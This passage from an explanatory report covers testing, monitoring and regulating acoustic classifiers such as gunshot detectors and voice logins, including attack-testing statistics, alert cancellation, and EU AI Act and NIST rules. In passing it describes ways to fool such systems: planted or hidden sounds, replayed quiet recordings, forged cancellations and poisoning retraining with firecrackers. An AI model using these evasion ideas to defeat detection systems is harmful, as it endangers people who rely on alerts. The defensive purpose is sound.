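| Forced triggers, for each kind of attack | At most 1% of attempts | None in 300 attempts |
| Cancellations that reach everyone who received the alert | At least 95% | 60 of 60 |

The figure of 300 comes from asking how high the attack's true success rate $p$ could be if every attempt failed. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

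$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 1% for 300 attempts. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The attempts also have to be independent, so the testers should vary the recording, the position and the background.

A limit of 1% per attempt may not be low enough. An attacker with twenty independent tries would have up to an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that twenty tries have a combined chance of success of at most 1% would take about 6,000 test attempts in a row, all of them failures. This may be practical for a bank, because software can play the recordings down a phone line overnight. Running that many tests with real glass isn't practical, so an alarm company would do better to add a vibration sensor than to try to prove that the microphone is almost never wrong.

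These limits apply only to the attacks the testers tried. The testers must know the defences, including the thresholds, any input processing and the sensor positions, because some defences that looked useful failed once researchers designed attacks to get around them. The testers should be independent of the vendor and report how much time they spent, since a week's work by experts is stronger evidence than an afternoon spent running downloaded software.

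Retakes also weaken the result. A product with a true forced-trigger rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a forced trigger. If the vendor can keep retaking the test, the chance of passing at least once in ten tests is about 40%, even if the product hasn't improved. A vendor whose product fails should have to explain what has changed before the next test, and the testers should use new sounds for it.

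### Watching a running system

Passing the acceptance test only shows how the system performed on the day of the test. Microphones age, people cover them and vendors change the software, so the operator needs to check the system regularly.

A useful check is to play a known sound at random times from a small fixed loudspeaker near each microphone. If the sound arrives much fainter than usual, something may be covering the microphone. If it doesn't arrive at all, the link may be down, or someone may have replaced the live audio with an earlier recording of a quiet night. The server should recognise the test from a secret schedule rather than from a marker in the sound, which an attacker could copy to have a real event dismissed as a test. These sounds check the equipment but not necessarily the classifier, which may ignore recordings as the Nest devices did, so the operator still needs to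 test it with occasional real events.

The system should also raise a fault when the sound level at a sensor is unusually high or low compared with its own history and its neighbours. The comparison with neighbours is useful because rain raises the level at every microphone in the district, whereas a hidden loudspeaker mainly affects the microphone beside it.

Counting alerts finds some attacks but not others. In the example city, chance alone would make the yearly number of alerts vary by about 14 (the square root of 194). Forty planted alerts in one week would be obvious. Spread over a year, they would add less than one to a weekly average of about four, though they would raise the year's total by nearly three times its usual variation. Hiding 20 shootings would remove only 19 alerts from the year's total, a drop that is hard to tell from chance.

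When noise drowns out the sound the system is supposed to detect, the lack of an alert doesn't show that the sound is absent. The operator should treat the channel as unavailable and switch to a fallback chosen beforehand. A home alarm can rely on its vibration and door sensors and message the owner. A city can tell dispatchers that part of the network is unavailable, so that they don't doubt a caller because there was no alert. A factory can run the machine slowly while someone watches the bearing temperature.

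For each alert, the log should hold the audio, the score, the threshold, the model version, the reviewer's answer and when each person received the message. It should also record what responders found, but nobody should treat an unconfirmed alert as a false one. Keeping the audio for later investigations poses a privacy risk, since ShotSpotter sensors can capture ordinary conversation up to about 14 metres away, according to a Bloomberg report that Tuccille cites. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few seconds around each alert and a small random sample of other sounds, and to record who listens to them.

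Every model update needs a new test. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same stored clips and examine each answer that changed. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 clips right and the new one 960, the update may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30 others. If all 30 are gunshots in the rain, the system has become worse in rain. The testers also have to compute fresh perturbations against the new version, and an automated search like Proteus can look for ordinary processing that causes new errors. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates and let the operator return to the previous version.

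### Cancelling an alert

When a reviewer finds a mistake after an alert has gone out, the correction helps only if it reaches the people acting on the alert. In October 2025, a camera system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook the way a student was holding something for a gun. Safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police still drew guns on the student. According to The Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the school's principal noticed the cancellation only after reporting the alert to a school police officer, and that enlarging the image on a phone could make a user overlook the text message.

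An audio system that sends alerts to phones could fail in the same way. A cancellation should replace the alert on the screen instead of arriving as a separate message, and it should go to everyone who received the original. If someone has forwarded the alert to the police, the cancellation must go to them too, and a dispatcher should confirm by radio that the officers on their way have received it. Sending alerts to fewer people also limits how many can act on an outdated one.

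The cancellation channel also needs protection, because an attacker who can forge a cancellation can suppress any alert. Each cancellation should carry the name of the person who issued it, and the software should verify that it came from them. The message "Review found no gunshot" is safer than "all clear", because the reviewer has heard a few seconds of audio and can't see the street.

### What the EU AI Act requires

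Articles 14 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require some of these measures for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Having a reviewer with only a few seconds to answer and no "uncertain" button would be weak evidence of compliance.

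*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against attacks that manipulate the training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording seems broad enough to cover a firecracker set off to fool the classifier as well as a computed perturbation.

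The article gives no figures, so a provider could declare 97% accuracy on ordinary sounds and disclose nothing about attacks. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms to those of machine-learning research. Until standards supply these details, a buyer has to put the attack success rates and sample sizes into the contract.

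Article 15 also requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, where biased outputs could influence later inputs. ShotSpotter's published classifier had a similar risk because it used recent nearby incidents as an input. If false alerts count as incidents, planted sounds could affect the score of the next bang on the same street.

Which audio classifiers these articles cover depends on their intended purpose.

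| Use | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Gunshot alerts that dispatch police or set their priority | High-risk, because the Act lists systems for dispatching emergency services |
| Voice login that only confirms a claimed identity | Not high-risk as a biometric system |
| Voice recognition that picks a person out of many | High-risk if it counts as remote biometric identification |
| Fake-speech detector that police use to judge a recording | Probably high-risk, because the Act lists systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence |
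| Monitor that protects workers from a dangerous machine | Possibly high-risk, but mainly under separate machinery rules |
| Home glass-break alarm | No obvious entry, unless it is used to dispatch police |

The exception for voice login appears in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. It applies only when the system's sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A bank that also compared callers' voices with a list of known fraudsters might lose the exception.

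A gunshot network in the high-risk class stays there even if a reviewer is added. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which is not yet final, treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not simply by requiring a person to be involved. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by selling the classifier and the dispatch software as separate modules.

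Lawmakers delayed these duties in July 2026. Under the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other safety laws. They do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. However, if such a system is intended for use by public authorities, as a police gunshot network is, it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

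The same regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory monitor falls under these requirements only if it counts as a safety component. A monitor used solely for quality control doesn't count as one unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety.

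### What NIST's guidance adds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. Buyers and vendors can use these terms to describe a threat model. The guidance discusses the limits of existing defences but sets no pass mark for a gunshot detector or a voice login.

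If the classifier is retrained on reviewers' labels, an attacker could manipulate its training data by repeatedly setting off firecrackers. Before each update, the vendor should check how many new training clips came from the same few addresses and have a second person label a sample of them.
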